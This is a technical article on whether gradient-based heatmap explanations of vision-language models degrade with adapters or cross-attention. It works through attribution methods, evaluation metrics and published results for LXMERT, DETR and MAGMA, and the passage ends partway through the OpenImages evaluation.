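# Do gradient-based explanations get worse in multimodal models with adapters or cross-attention?

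## How image-text models are joined and what gradient explanations assume

An image-text model, or vision-language model, is a neural network that takes a picture and text and writes text in reply. It usually consists of a separately trained image encoder and language model, plus a smaller module, the connector, which carries image information from the encoder into the language model. A gradient-based explanation of such a model is a heatmap over the picture that marks the parts that led to the model's words. A program computes it by passing derivatives backwards through the network, from the output to the input.

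Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) reported in *ATMAN* that gradient-based heatmaps scored lower than those from their own gradient-free method on a model with adapters, which are small trained modules inside the language model. They suggested that the adapters might be the reason but left the cause open. They also claimed an advantage over gradient methods on a second model, whose parts exchange information through cross-attention.

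### From a picture to an answer

LLaVA-1.5, presented by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, is easy to follow because it has few parts. One example in the paper is a question about the colour of a man's shirt, to be answered in a single word or phrase, and the reply is "Yellow."

The picture goes first to the image encoder, a vision transformer from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder divides the picture, which is 336 pixels on a side, into a 24-by-24 grid of 14-pixel squares and turns each of the 576 squares, or patches, into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors are called image tokens, and they represent image content in the way that text tokens represent words or pieces of words. According to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), each image token in the version with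 seven billion parameters has 1,024 numbers, which the connector converts into 4,096, the size of a token in the language model, Vicuna. The model then joins the converted image tokens and the tokens of the question into one sequence, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes, and Vicuna produces the answer one token at a time.

Inside both transformers, tokens exchange content through attention. For each token $i$ the layer computes a query, compares it with a key from every token $j$, and turns the comparisons into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one. In the notation of Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, token $i$ then receives

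$$\text{Attn}(e_i)=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W_V e_j ,$$

where $e_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $W_V$ a trained matrix. The full table of weights is the attention map. In self-attention the queries and keys come from the same sequence. In cross-attention the queries come from one set of tokens, for example the text, and the keys and values from another, for example the image patches. Between the attention layers sit feed-forward layers, small networks that process each token by itself.

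Each of these layers has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output: $h' = h + F(h)$. The derivative of $h'$ with respect to $h$ is $1 + F'(h)$ (with the identity matrix in place of 1 when $h$ is a vector), so part of the backward signal returns unchanged and part passes through the layer. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed studies from January 2020 to January 2024 and noted that explanation research has concentrated on self-attention. Few researchers have closely examined residual connections, although they carry a large share of the information, and cross-attention remains hard to interpret.

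### Four kinds of connector

The connector in LLaVA-1.5 is a projector, a small network that converts each image token separately into the language model's format. The first LLaVA used a single linear layer. When Liu and colleagues used two layers instead, the score on MME, a perception test, rose from 1323.8 to 1355.2. A projector cannot move content from one patch to another, so output token 40 depends only on input token 40.

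Adapters sit elsewhere, inside the layers of the language model. Eichenberg, Black and colleagues (2021), in *MAGMA*, froze the weights of GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and trained adapters of the form

$$A(h) = h + \lambda\, W^{up}\,\varphi(W^{down} h).$$

The matrix $W^{down}$ shrinks the token's vector, $\varphi$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W^{up}$ restores the original width. The factor $\lambda$ scales the correction. In the backward pass, the correction contributes the term $\lambda W^{up} D\, W^{down}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each active ReLU and a zero for each inactive one. An adapter processes each token separately, so it moves no information from image tokens to text tokens. The image enters MAGMA through a linear projector, which places 49 or 144 image tokens, depending on the encoder, at the start of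 the sequence. A fault in MAGMA's heatmaps could therefore come from the projector, the adapters, or something else.

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, kept the picture out of the text sequence altogether. Between the frozen layers of a language model they inserted cross-attention layers, in which the text tokens supply the queries and the image tokens $v$ supply the keys and values. A gate scales the contribution of each new layer:

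$$h' = h + \tanh(g)\cdot\text{CrossAttn}(h, v).$$

The trained parameter $g$ starts at zero, so at first the model gives exactly the output of the original language model. Every derivative that reaches the image through this layer contains the factor $\tanh(g)$. When $g$ is near zero, almost no gradient passes back through the layer, even to patches with large attention weights.

A resampler uses cross-attention to compress the picture before the language model receives it. In *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), the resampler is the Q-Former, a transformer with 188 million parameters and 32 learned query tokens. In every other block, the queries collect content from the frozen encoder's output, which in one configuration is 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers, less than a tenth as many numbers in total, and a linear layer converts them for the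 language model. Each of the 32 vectors can mix content from all the patches, so none corresponds to a particular place in the picture. Flamingo also has a resampler, and its cross-attention layers use only the resampler's 64 output tokens, not the encoder's grid.

Vo remarks that the choice among such designs often depends more on context length, memory and the freedom to modify the language model than on theory. The term "adapter" is also used loosely. The same book counts the connectors of Flamingo and BLIP-2 among "lightweight projection or adapter layers", whereas the suspicion about MAGMA concerns only the modules inside the language model.

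### Heatmaps from derivatives

Let $F(x)$ be the model's score for the word "Yellow", and let $x_i$ be one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel or one component of an image token. The plain gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score would change if $x_i$ changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers.

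Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the value, $x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. The idea comes from linear models. If $F = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ and the input is $(1, 4)$, the slopes are 3 and 2, but the contributions are 3 and 8, which add up to the score of 11. For an image token, the program sums the products over the vector's components and colours the patch according to the total.

Both methods can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, the slope is zero, and the heatmap gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, for example a black image, blends it step by step into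 the actual picture and accumulates the slopes along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

In the one-input network, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by two gives the input its full contribution of 1. The contributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. Its result depends on the choice of baseline and path, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the proofs that single out this method fix the path and the class of methods in advance.

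Grad-CAM works further inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose late layers still form a grid over the picture. Each feature map $A^k$ holds the strength of one learned feature at every grid position. The method averages the slopes over the $Z$ positions to get one weight per feature, and then adds up the weighted maps:

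$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big).$$

The final ReLU discards positions that count against the answer. In a transformer, the image tokens, arranged in their grid, replace the feature maps. Because gradients are averaged across positions, a feature that supports the answer in one corner of the image and opposes it in another can disappear from the map when its gradients cancel.

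Relevance propagation passes the score backwards, layer by layer, using fixed rules. In the simplest rule, a unit that received 4 from one input and 2 from another, and that holds relevance 6, returns 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Sundararajan and colleagues object that such methods can produce different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function. This matters in practice for connectors, because two modules with identical behaviour could receive different heatmaps only because their layers are arranged differently. A 2021 method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf weights attention maps by their gradients.

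### Four assumptions behind the heatmaps

A reader of a heatmap wants to know how much worse the answer would be without a given patch. A gradient gives the slope at one point, so gradient-based methods assume that this slope approximates the effect of removing the patch. Deiseroth and colleagues write this as an approximate equality between a derivative of the model's loss and the change in loss when an input is left out, and their own method measures that change. For a linear model, the equality is exact if the slope is multiplied by the size of the change. It fails completely for the one-input network above, and every ReLU, softmax or gate between the image and the output word can also flatten the curve. Measuring removal has a limitation too, because if two patches each suffice for the answer, removing either one alone changes nothing.

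Relevance propagation also assumes that total relevance stays the same as it is passed backward through the network. Suppose a residual connection adds 4 from the direct path and 2 from the layer, and the sum has relevance 6. A rule that assigns all 6 to each path doubles the total, and the error grows with every layer. Integrated gradients preserve the overall total because they satisfy completeness, but plain gradients don't guarantee this, and ordinary transformer layers can change the total even in a model without a connector.

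Methods that use only attention maps assume that tokens mix only in attention and that the other layers can be ignored. The first assumption holds within a standard transformer, since feed-forward layers, projectors and adapters all process each token separately. It fails for the convolutional encoder in the main MAGMA models, which mixes neighbouring positions throughout. Even where the first assumption holds, the second does not follow, because a layer that processes tokens separately, such as an adapter, can still double a token's content, cancel it, or turn it into something to which the next attention layer gives no weight. A method that combines attention maps with gradients captures the adapter's effect on the gradients, but it has no separate term for how the adapter changed the token.

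The last assumption is that each token still represents the image patch at its position. A projector preserves the order of the tokens, so a program can colour patch 40 with the relevance of token 40. This match is only approximate, because self-attention in the encoder has already mixed information between patches, and token 40 may hold content from the far side of the image. The output tokens of a resampler such as the Q-Former don't correspond to individual patches, so a score for one of its 32 query tokens can't be assigned to a location until a further step traces it back through the cross-attention to the patches.

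### Scoring a heatmap

Localisation scores compare a heatmap with a region that people marked as the object. Selvaraju and colleagues used two such scores. For the first, they kept the pixels above 15 per cent of the map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece and compared it with the annotated box. The second, the pointing game, counts a hit when the hottest point lies on the object. Researchers also calculate precision (the share of the heat that falls on the object) and recall (the share of the object that the heat covers).

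*RISE* (2018) introduced deletion and insertion scores, arguing that human judgement cannot establish whether a heatmap shows the true cause of a decision. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and the score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A steep drop in confidence gives a small area, so a lower score is better (*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, 2020). For the insertion score, the program adds the pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a higher score is better.

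Suppose an image is divided into four patches. Patches A and B show the man's shirt, C shows a yellow car beside him, and D shows pavement. The model answers "Yellow" with confidence 0.9 and takes the colour mostly from the car. Removing C lowers the confidence by 0.6, removing either A or B alone lowers it by 0.1, and removing D doesn't change it. One heatmap puts 0.5 of its heat on A, 0.4 on B and 0.1 on C. The other puts 0.7 on C, 0.15 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.05 on D.

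| | Heat mostly on the shirt | Heat mostly on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat on the shirt | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Confidence as patches disappear | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.525 | 0.275 |
| Confidence as patches return | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.475 | 0.725 |

The shirt map scores better on localisation and worse on the other two measures. It shows where a person would look, but the car map is the faithful one because it shows what the model used. A low localisation score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that it worked and the model relied on something outside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues found a real example in a photograph of a butterfly, where integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf.

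Deletion and insertion both test the model on pictures with missing patches, which are unlike anything in the training data, so the confidence may fall because the picture looks strange and not because the missing patch mattered. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion, which begins from the real picture, to insertion, which begins from a black one. The same paper found that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. In the four-patch example, the two scores mirror each other only because the effects of the patches add up. If either shirt patch alone were enough for the answer, a map with the order A, B, C, D and a map with the order A, C, B, D would get the same insertion score but different deletion scores.

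### Two meanings of "degrade"

The claim that gradient-based heatmaps get worse in certain models can mean that they score worse than another method on the same model, or that they score worse than the same method does on another model. For example, on a model with adapters, a gradient method might score 50 and a perturbation method, which changes parts of the input or of the attention and measures the effect, might score 60. If the two methods also score 50 and 60 on a model without adapters, the gradient method is weaker on both models, and the adapters haven't lowered its score. If the gradient method scores 60 on the model without adapters, something about the model with adapters has lowered its score.

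Only a comparison between models can show the connector's effect, and existing models seldom differ in the connector alone. For example, LLaVA-1.5 has a projector and InstructBLIP, which is based on BLIP-2, has a Q-Former, but the two also differ in image resolution and pretraining data. Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 takes 336-pixel images and was pretrained on 558,000 image-text pairs, while InstructBLIP takes 224-pixel images and was pretrained on 129 million pairs.

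## LXMERT, VisualBERT and DETR: relevance rules written for cross-attention

In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) introduced the first rules for tracing relevance through cross-attention. To their knowledge, every earlier method for explaining transformers relied heavily on self-attention and had no version for other kinds of attention. Deiseroth and colleagues later applied the method to MAGMA and BLIP, and other researchers have applied it to LLaVA.

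Chefer and colleagues tested their method on three models: VisualBERT, LXMERT and DETR. VisualBERT puts image and text tokens into a single sequence and processes them with ordinary self-attention. LXMERT keeps two sequences and connects them with cross-attention layers, through which the text and the image each draw on the other. Both models answer questions about pictures by choosing from a fixed list of answers, based on a classification token that collects information from the other tokens. Their image tokens represent object regions found by a separate detector, 36 per picture in LXMERT, so a heatmap ranks boxes rather than patches.

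DETR is an object detector and does not process text. Its encoder applies self-attention to the image features. Its decoder starts with a set of query tokens, each of which can become one detected object, and these queries receive image information from the encoder through cross-attention. Information flows only one way, as in Flamingo.

### Attention rollout

The method builds on attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed for text models. In the upper layers of a transformer each token is already a mixture of many inputs, so a large attention weight on the fifth token doesn't mean that the fifth word mattered. Rollout therefore multiplies the attention maps of all the layers. It first averages the heads, which are the parallel attention maps within one layer, and then mixes the average $W$ with the identity matrix $I$, which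 stands for the residual connection:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)} .$$

Suppose that in the first of two layers, token 1 attends only to token 2, and the classification token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the classification token attends only to token 1. The second layer's attention map alone gives token 2 no relevance. Rollout gives the classification token 1/2 and tokens 1 and 2 1/4 each.

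Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out words one at a time, recorded how the prediction changed, and correlated the changes with the attention scores. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead, both correlations were close to zero (0.09 and 0.13). They warned that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions, chiefly that tokens combine linearly from layer to layer.

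Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that rollout produces the same map whichever answer is being explained. It also doesn't distinguish tokens that support the answer from tokens that count against it, so contributions that should cancel add up instead. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) repeats the point that a token can receive a lot of attention without being important for the output.

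### The first version, with relevance propagation

Chefer and colleagues published two versions of their method, and later papers don't always make clear which one they used. They presented the first at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2021. It weights each attention map by gradients and by relevance:

$$\bar A = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot R)^+\big].$$

Here $\nabla A$ is the derivative of the answer's score with respect to each attention weight, $R$ is the relevance that a propagation rule assigns to that weight, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The plus sign replaces negative products with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads. The explanation is the product of the $\bar A$ of all layers, as in rollout.

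Most of the work in this version goes into computing $R$. The simplest rule divides relevance in proportion to the values being combined, but at a residual connection this can produce very large parts when the two values have opposite signs. For example, 100 and −99 sum to 1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99, which preserves the total. The paper rescales the parts in proportion to their absolute values, which gives about 0.503 and 0.497. Multiplying attention weights by values needs a similar correction, because the simple rule doesn't preserve the total there.

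This version requires a programmer to write a special backward rule for every type of layer in the network, and it covers only self-attention.

### Rules for both kinds of attention

The second version, presented at ICCV later in 2021, drops relevance propagation and uses the attention map itself in place of $R$:

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial F}{\partial A}.$$

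Suppose two heads each give a patch an attention weight of 0.5, and the slope of the answer's score with respect to that weight is 0.4 in the first head and −0.4 in the second. The rule multiplies each weight by its slope, which gives 0.2 and −0.2, then sets the negative product to zero and averages the two to get 0.1. A plain average of the attention weights would be 0.5 whichever answer was being explained.

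The program then keeps four tables. $R^{tt}$ records how much each text token depends on each original text token, $R^{ii}$ does the same for image tokens, $R^{ti}$ records how much text tokens depend on image tokens, and $R^{it}$ records the reverse. Before the first layer, each token depends only on itself, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ start as identity matrices and the two mixed tables start at zero. The program computes the gradients in a backward pass, then updates the tables layer by layer in the order the model ran the layers.

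For a self-attention layer among the text tokens, the updates are

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A\,R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar A\,R^{ti}.$$

The old table on the right-hand side represents the residual connection, and the product adds what the layer has mixed in. The second update is needed because a text token may already carry image content from an earlier cross-attention layer, and other text tokens that attend to it receive that content too.

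Before a cross-attention layer, the program normalises the self-attention tables. It subtracts the identity matrix, divides each row of the remainder by its sum, and adds the identity matrix back:

$$\bar R = \frac{R - I}{\text{row sums of } (R - I)} + I .$$

Without this step, the table's values for mixing between tokens would be tiny, because each is computed using a gradient. Chefer and colleagues wanted a token's own content and the content it had taken from other tokens to count equally.

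For a cross-attention layer in which text draws on the image, the updates are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^{\top}\,\bar A\,\bar R^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A\,R^{it}.$$

In the first update, $\bar A$ records which image tokens the text attended to, $\bar R^{ii}$ traces those tokens back to the image positions their content came from, and $(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}$ accounts for earlier mixing among the text tokens. The second update accounts for image tokens in LXMERT that may have absorbed information from the question and can now pass it back to the text. DETR doesn't need this update because its encoder receives nothing from the decoder.

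The heatmap shows one row of relevance scores, which is the classification token's row in $R^{ti}$ for LXMERT and the row of the query that detected the object for DETR. VisualBERT has a single sequence and needs only the first self-attention update, so the two versions differ there only in how they average the heads.

### One decoder token and three patches

A small case shows how the cross-attention rule traces content back. One decoder token attends to three encoder positions, and its gradient-weighted map is $\bar A = (0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0)$. Earlier, the encoder's self-attention had moved content from patch 3 to position 1. After normalisation, the encoder's row for position 1 is $(1.5,\ 0,\ 0.5)$ and its row for position 2 is $(0,\ 2,\ 0)$. The row for position 3 doesn't matter, because its weight is zero. With no earlier mixing in the decoder, the factor on the left is the identity, and the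 update gives

$$0.2\,(1.5,\ 0,\ 0.5) + 0.1\,(0,\ 2,\ 0) = (0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1).$$

Patch 3 receives 0.1, although the decoder never attended to position 3. A heatmap drawn from the last cross-attention map would show zero for that patch. If the object that decided the answer were in patch 3, that heatmap would be wrong even though all its gradients were correct.

### Removing tokens from LXMERT and VisualBERT

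For the two question-answering models, Chefer and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 examples from the validation set of VQA, a collection of questions about photographs. They removed tokens from either the picture or the question step by step and measured the model's accuracy. Removing the most relevant tokens first should make accuracy drop sharply, so a small area under the accuracy curve is good. This test is close to the deletion score, but it measures accuracy instead of confidence and removes tokens instead of pixels. When the least relevant tokens are removed first, accuracy should stay high, so a large area is good.

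The new method was compared with five others. Raw attention uses the last layer's attention map. Partial relevance propagation weights the last layer's heads by their relevance, and Grad-CAM weights them by their gradients. Rollout and the CVPR version combine all the self-attention layers, but Chefer and colleagues gave them only the last cross-attention map for the step between image and text. In each cell of the table, the first number is the area when the least relevant tokens are removed first (higher is better), and the second is the area when the most relevant are removed first (lower is better).

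| | LXMERT, image | LXMERT, text | VisualBERT, image | VisualBERT, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCV version | 63.24 / 51.10 | 48.70 / 21.61 | 68.40 / 49.90 | 52.79 / 31.66 |
| CVPR version | 61.46 / 52.75 | 48.24 / 21.68 | 68.19 / 49.39 | 49.68 / 33.91 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 / 54.17 | 38.32 / 32.56 | 67.68 / 50.85 | 46.99 / 36.52 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 60.90 / 52.82 | 45.15 / 24.22 | 67.42 / 51.22 | 46.51 / 36.85 |
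| Grad-CAM | 60.08 / 59.21 | 37.99 / 34.14 | 65.89 / 63 | 44.31 / 41.45 |
| Rollout | 58.64 / 57.23 | 32.05 / 39.29 | 67.44 / 58.41 | 40.93 / 40.77 |

On images, the new rules gain 1.8 and 1.7 points over the CVPR version on LXMERT, which has cross-attention. On VisualBERT, which doesn't, they gain 0.2 points in one test and lose 0.5 in the other. The largest gains in the table, however, are on VisualBERT's text (3.1 and 2.3 points). Because VisualBERT has no cross-attention, these gains can only come from leaving relevance propagation out of the head average.

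Some of LXMERT's gain may have the same origin. In the supplement, Chefer and colleagues put relevance propagation back into the new method and repeated the LXMERT tests. The image scores became 62.41 and 51.10. The cross-attention rules therefore improve on the CVPR version, which averages the heads in the same way, by about 1 point in the first test and 1.7 in the second. The effect is real but modest, and the paper's phrase "clear advantage" fits the comparison with Grad-CAM and rollout better than the one with the CVPR version.

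Grad-CAM's scores bear more directly on whether cross-attention damages gradient-based heatmaps. When the most relevant image tokens are removed first, Grad-CAM is 5 points worse than raw attention on LXMERT and 12 points worse on VisualBERT. On ViT-Base, an image classifier with neither text nor cross-attention, Chefer and colleagues measured 34.06 for Grad-CAM and 23.99 for raw attention, which makes Grad-CAM 10 points worse there too. The models differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but Grad-CAM clearly does badly even in a model without cross-attention.

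Token removal reveals little about whether a heatmap of the picture is right if the model can answer from the text alone. Accuracy never fell to zero in these tests, even after the whole picture was removed, because the question alone often suggests a plausible answer. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, regard this as a general flaw of tests that disturb one input at a time. This flaw may be one reason why the image scores of most methods on LXMERT are so close together.

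### Turning DETR's heatmaps into object masks

Chefer and colleagues used DETR to test how well heatmaps locate objects. The model had been trained only to draw boxes around objects, and they ran it on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. For every detection with a probability above 50 per cent, they computed a heatmap, split it into foreground and background with an automatic threshold, and compared the resulting mask with the outline. They scored the masks by average precision (AP), which rises when more of the masks match an object and fewer objects go unmatched.

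| | All | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCV version | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 |
| CVPR version | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Here the new method scores almost twice as high as the CVPR version, but the conditions were lenient. A mask normally counts as a match when its overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) is at least 0.5. Chefer and colleagues lowered this minimum to 0.2, which two regions of equal size reach by sharing one third of their area instead of two thirds. The paper also leaves out results for small objects, on the grounds that a mask can't be good enough unless DETR's own box is. With a stricter threshold, the older methods scored barely above chance and the new one only two to three times better than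 chance.

The older methods were also at a disadvantage because they used only the last of the several cross-attention layers in DETR's decoder, as they did on LXMERT. The table therefore compares a method that has rules for cross-attention with methods that have none, which the new method's paper adapted for the comparison. It doesn't include a perturbation method, so we can't tell from it whether gradient-based methods do worse on such a model than a method without gradients would. And since the masks measure localisation, a low score doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful.

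### Taking the rules apart

The supplement also reports results with parts of the method removed. On DETR, AP falls from 13.1 to 11.7 without the normalisation, and to 11.5 if the cross-attention update adds $\bar A$ alone, without tracing it back through self-attention. The two results are probably close because without normalisation the recorded mixing is tiny, so $\bar R$ is almost the identity matrix.

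The step that restored patch 3's share in the worked example thus adds 1.6 points of AP. The stripped-down rule still beats the CVPR version by 4.3 points, so most of the gain on DETR must come from simpler changes, including adding up all the cross-attention layers instead of using only the last one, as the older method did. Rollout's result supports this, since its DETR version traced the last cross-attention map back through the encoder but had an AP of 0.1.

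The method needs to accumulate relevance across layers. When Chefer and colleagues kept only the newest table at each step, AP fell to 0.1. On LXMERT's images, the two removal tests then gave 60.41 and 60.40. The ranking had become useless, since removing the most relevant tokens first did no more damage than removing the least relevant first.

The other two changes hardly mattered on LXMERT. Without tracing through self-attention, the image score dropped from 63.24 to 62.18 in one test and improved from 51.10 to 50.57 in the other, where lower is better. The supplement attributes this to the 36 object regions. With so few candidates, the top region is usually the same under every variant, and that region is often enough to answer the question. An image encoder that produces hundreds of patches and mixes them heavily is closer to DETR in this respect.

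### Later criticism and missing terms

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether a highlighted token actually supports the answer, which the area under a curve can miss. They removed the token with the largest weight in each explanation and counted a violation if the weight was positive but the model's confidence rose. They applied the test to nine explanation methods on several models, including LXMERT and VisualBERT, and almost all the methods produced violations. Raw attention was among the worst. Methods that multiply attention by its gradient, including the ICCV version, did much better, which supports the gradient term in the rules. Liu and colleagues also found that violations depend on how complex the model's architecture is, so it remains possible that some ways of joining image and text make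 gradients less reliable.

A different objection concerns the residual connection. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, point out that the rules simply add the old table and the newly mixed part, whatever their importance in that layer. They replaced the sum with a weighted one,

$$R \leftarrow \alpha R + \beta \bar A R, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

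and estimated the weights for each layer from the tokens' values multiplied by their gradients. In an ablation on text tokens, these weights did better than fixed weights of one half. Against the ICCV version, Huang and colleagues report an advantage on text. On images they claim an advantage only over rollout, so their correction doesn't clearly improve the part of the explanation that a heatmap displays.

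Huang and colleagues tested two models that use the same frozen CLIP encoders. One merges image and text in eight layers of self-attention, the other in three layers with cross-attention. The two have almost the same number of parameters and similar accuracy on VQA, at 65.1 and 65.9 per cent respectively. Comparing them could therefore come close to isolating the effect of cross-attention on a heatmap. However, Huang and colleagues compared explanation methods within each model and didn't test whether the same method gets worse in the model with cross-attention.

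The rules also have no term for anything outside the attention maps. Feed-forward layers, adapters, projectors and the value vectors, which hold the content that attention moves, affect the heatmap only indirectly. They do so through the gradients $\nabla A$ and through the attention maps of later layers, whose queries and keys depend on them. If an adapter weakens an image feature, the gradients for the attention weights that delivered the feature shrink, which changes the heatmap. As with plain gradients, the heatmap can still miss a decisive patch when the output barely responds to small changes in the attention weights.

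The normalisation discards some of the information in the gradients. In the worked example, the self-attention part of the encoder's first row might have been $(0.4,\ 0,\ 0.4)$ before the program divided it by its sum. If a projector behind the encoder nearly erases whatever self-attention added at position 1, the gradients become very small, and the same part of the row shrinks to, say, $(0.001,\ 0,\ 0.001)$. Dividing by the sum turns both versions into $(0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5)$. If the cross-attention weights stay the same, patch 3 receives 0.1 in both cases, although in the second almost none of its content reached the decoder.

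Newer methods restore some of the missing content. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) multiplies each attention weight by the sending token's value vector, after the layer's output matrix has transformed it. It then measures how far the result points in the same direction as the receiving token's whole update. A token with a large attention weight scores low if its transformed value vector is close to zero. The measure still covers only the attention block, so it excludes any changes that an adapter or feed-forward layer makes to the token afterwards.

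## MAGMA and BLIP: the experiment that raised the question about adapters

MAGMA has adapters in the layers of its language model, and Chefer's rules have no term for them. Deiseroth and colleagues nevertheless ran Chefer's method on MAGMA to compare it with AtMan, their own perturbation method. Their main aim was to save memory, and AtMan only runs the model forwards. Chefer's method also needs a backward pass, which uses the stored results of every layer and takes almost twice as much memory as producing the answer, so with a large model it may not fit on the graphics card.

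The idea that adapters harm gradients came later, as a possible reason why the gradient methods also scored lower. It doesn't appear in the first preprint by Deiseroth and colleagues, from January 2023. There, they only remark that AtMan's own heatmaps still contain flaws, which may come from the method or from the transformer architecture.

### Damping a token and its look-alikes

For each input token, AtMan reduces the attention that the token receives and measures how much harder the answer becomes to predict, using the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the target word. In one example, the text is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The loss is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18 per cent. Reducing the attention to "burgers" raises the loss to 14.2, a probability of less than one in a million. No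 other word has such a large effect, so "burgers" gets the highest relevance.

The program makes the change inside the attention layers, before the softmax, which turns raw scores into weights that add up to one. Let $H_{kj}$ be the raw score with which token $k$ attends to token $j$. In every layer and head, the program multiplies the scores for the chosen token by $1-f$. Deiseroth and colleagues set $f$ to 0.9, which leaves a tenth of each score. The program then runs the model, records the loss and moves on to the next token. A picture in MAGMA takes 144 such runs.

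Damping a single token often fails on pictures. If a panda covers twenty patches, the other nineteen still supply everything the model needs to name it. AtMan therefore also damps the tokens that resemble the chosen one. Before the first layer, the program computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between the vectors of tokens $i$ and $j$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When token $i$ is the chosen one, the scores for every token $j$ with a similarity of at least 0.7 become

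$$\tilde H_{kj} = (1 - f\,s_{ij})\,H_{kj},$$

and all other scores stay as they were. A token with similarity 0.8 keeps 28 per cent of its score, and a token with similarity 0.6 keeps all of it. The relevance of token $i$ is the loss with damping minus the loss without.

AtMan damps a token by multiplying its raw score by 0.1, which pulls the score towards zero but doesn't remove the token, because the softmax still gives weight to a score of zero. Suppose a token with a score of 2 competes with two tokens whose scores are 0. Damping cuts its attention weight from 0.79 to 0.38. If its score is −2, however, damping raises the weight from 0.06 to 0.29, so a token that contributed very little now contributes more. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried adding $\log f$ to the score, which always lowers the weight, but this worked less well in combination with the similarity step. Masking tokens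 completely also did worse. Neither AtMan's heatmaps nor the gradient maps can therefore be treated as ground truth.

### The OpenImages test

For the main comparison, Deiseroth and colleagues used OpenImages, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the outlines of objects. They kept pictures that were close to square and at least 200 pixels on the shorter side, then sampled at most 200 per class of object, leaving 27,871. They gave each picture to MAGMA-6B, the version with six billion parameters, with the prompt "This is a picture of", and used each method to explain the name of the marked object.

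Let $x_i$ be the heat on image token $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the token lies on the object and 0 if it doesn't. The two scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\max_i(x_i)\,\sum_i y_i}.$$

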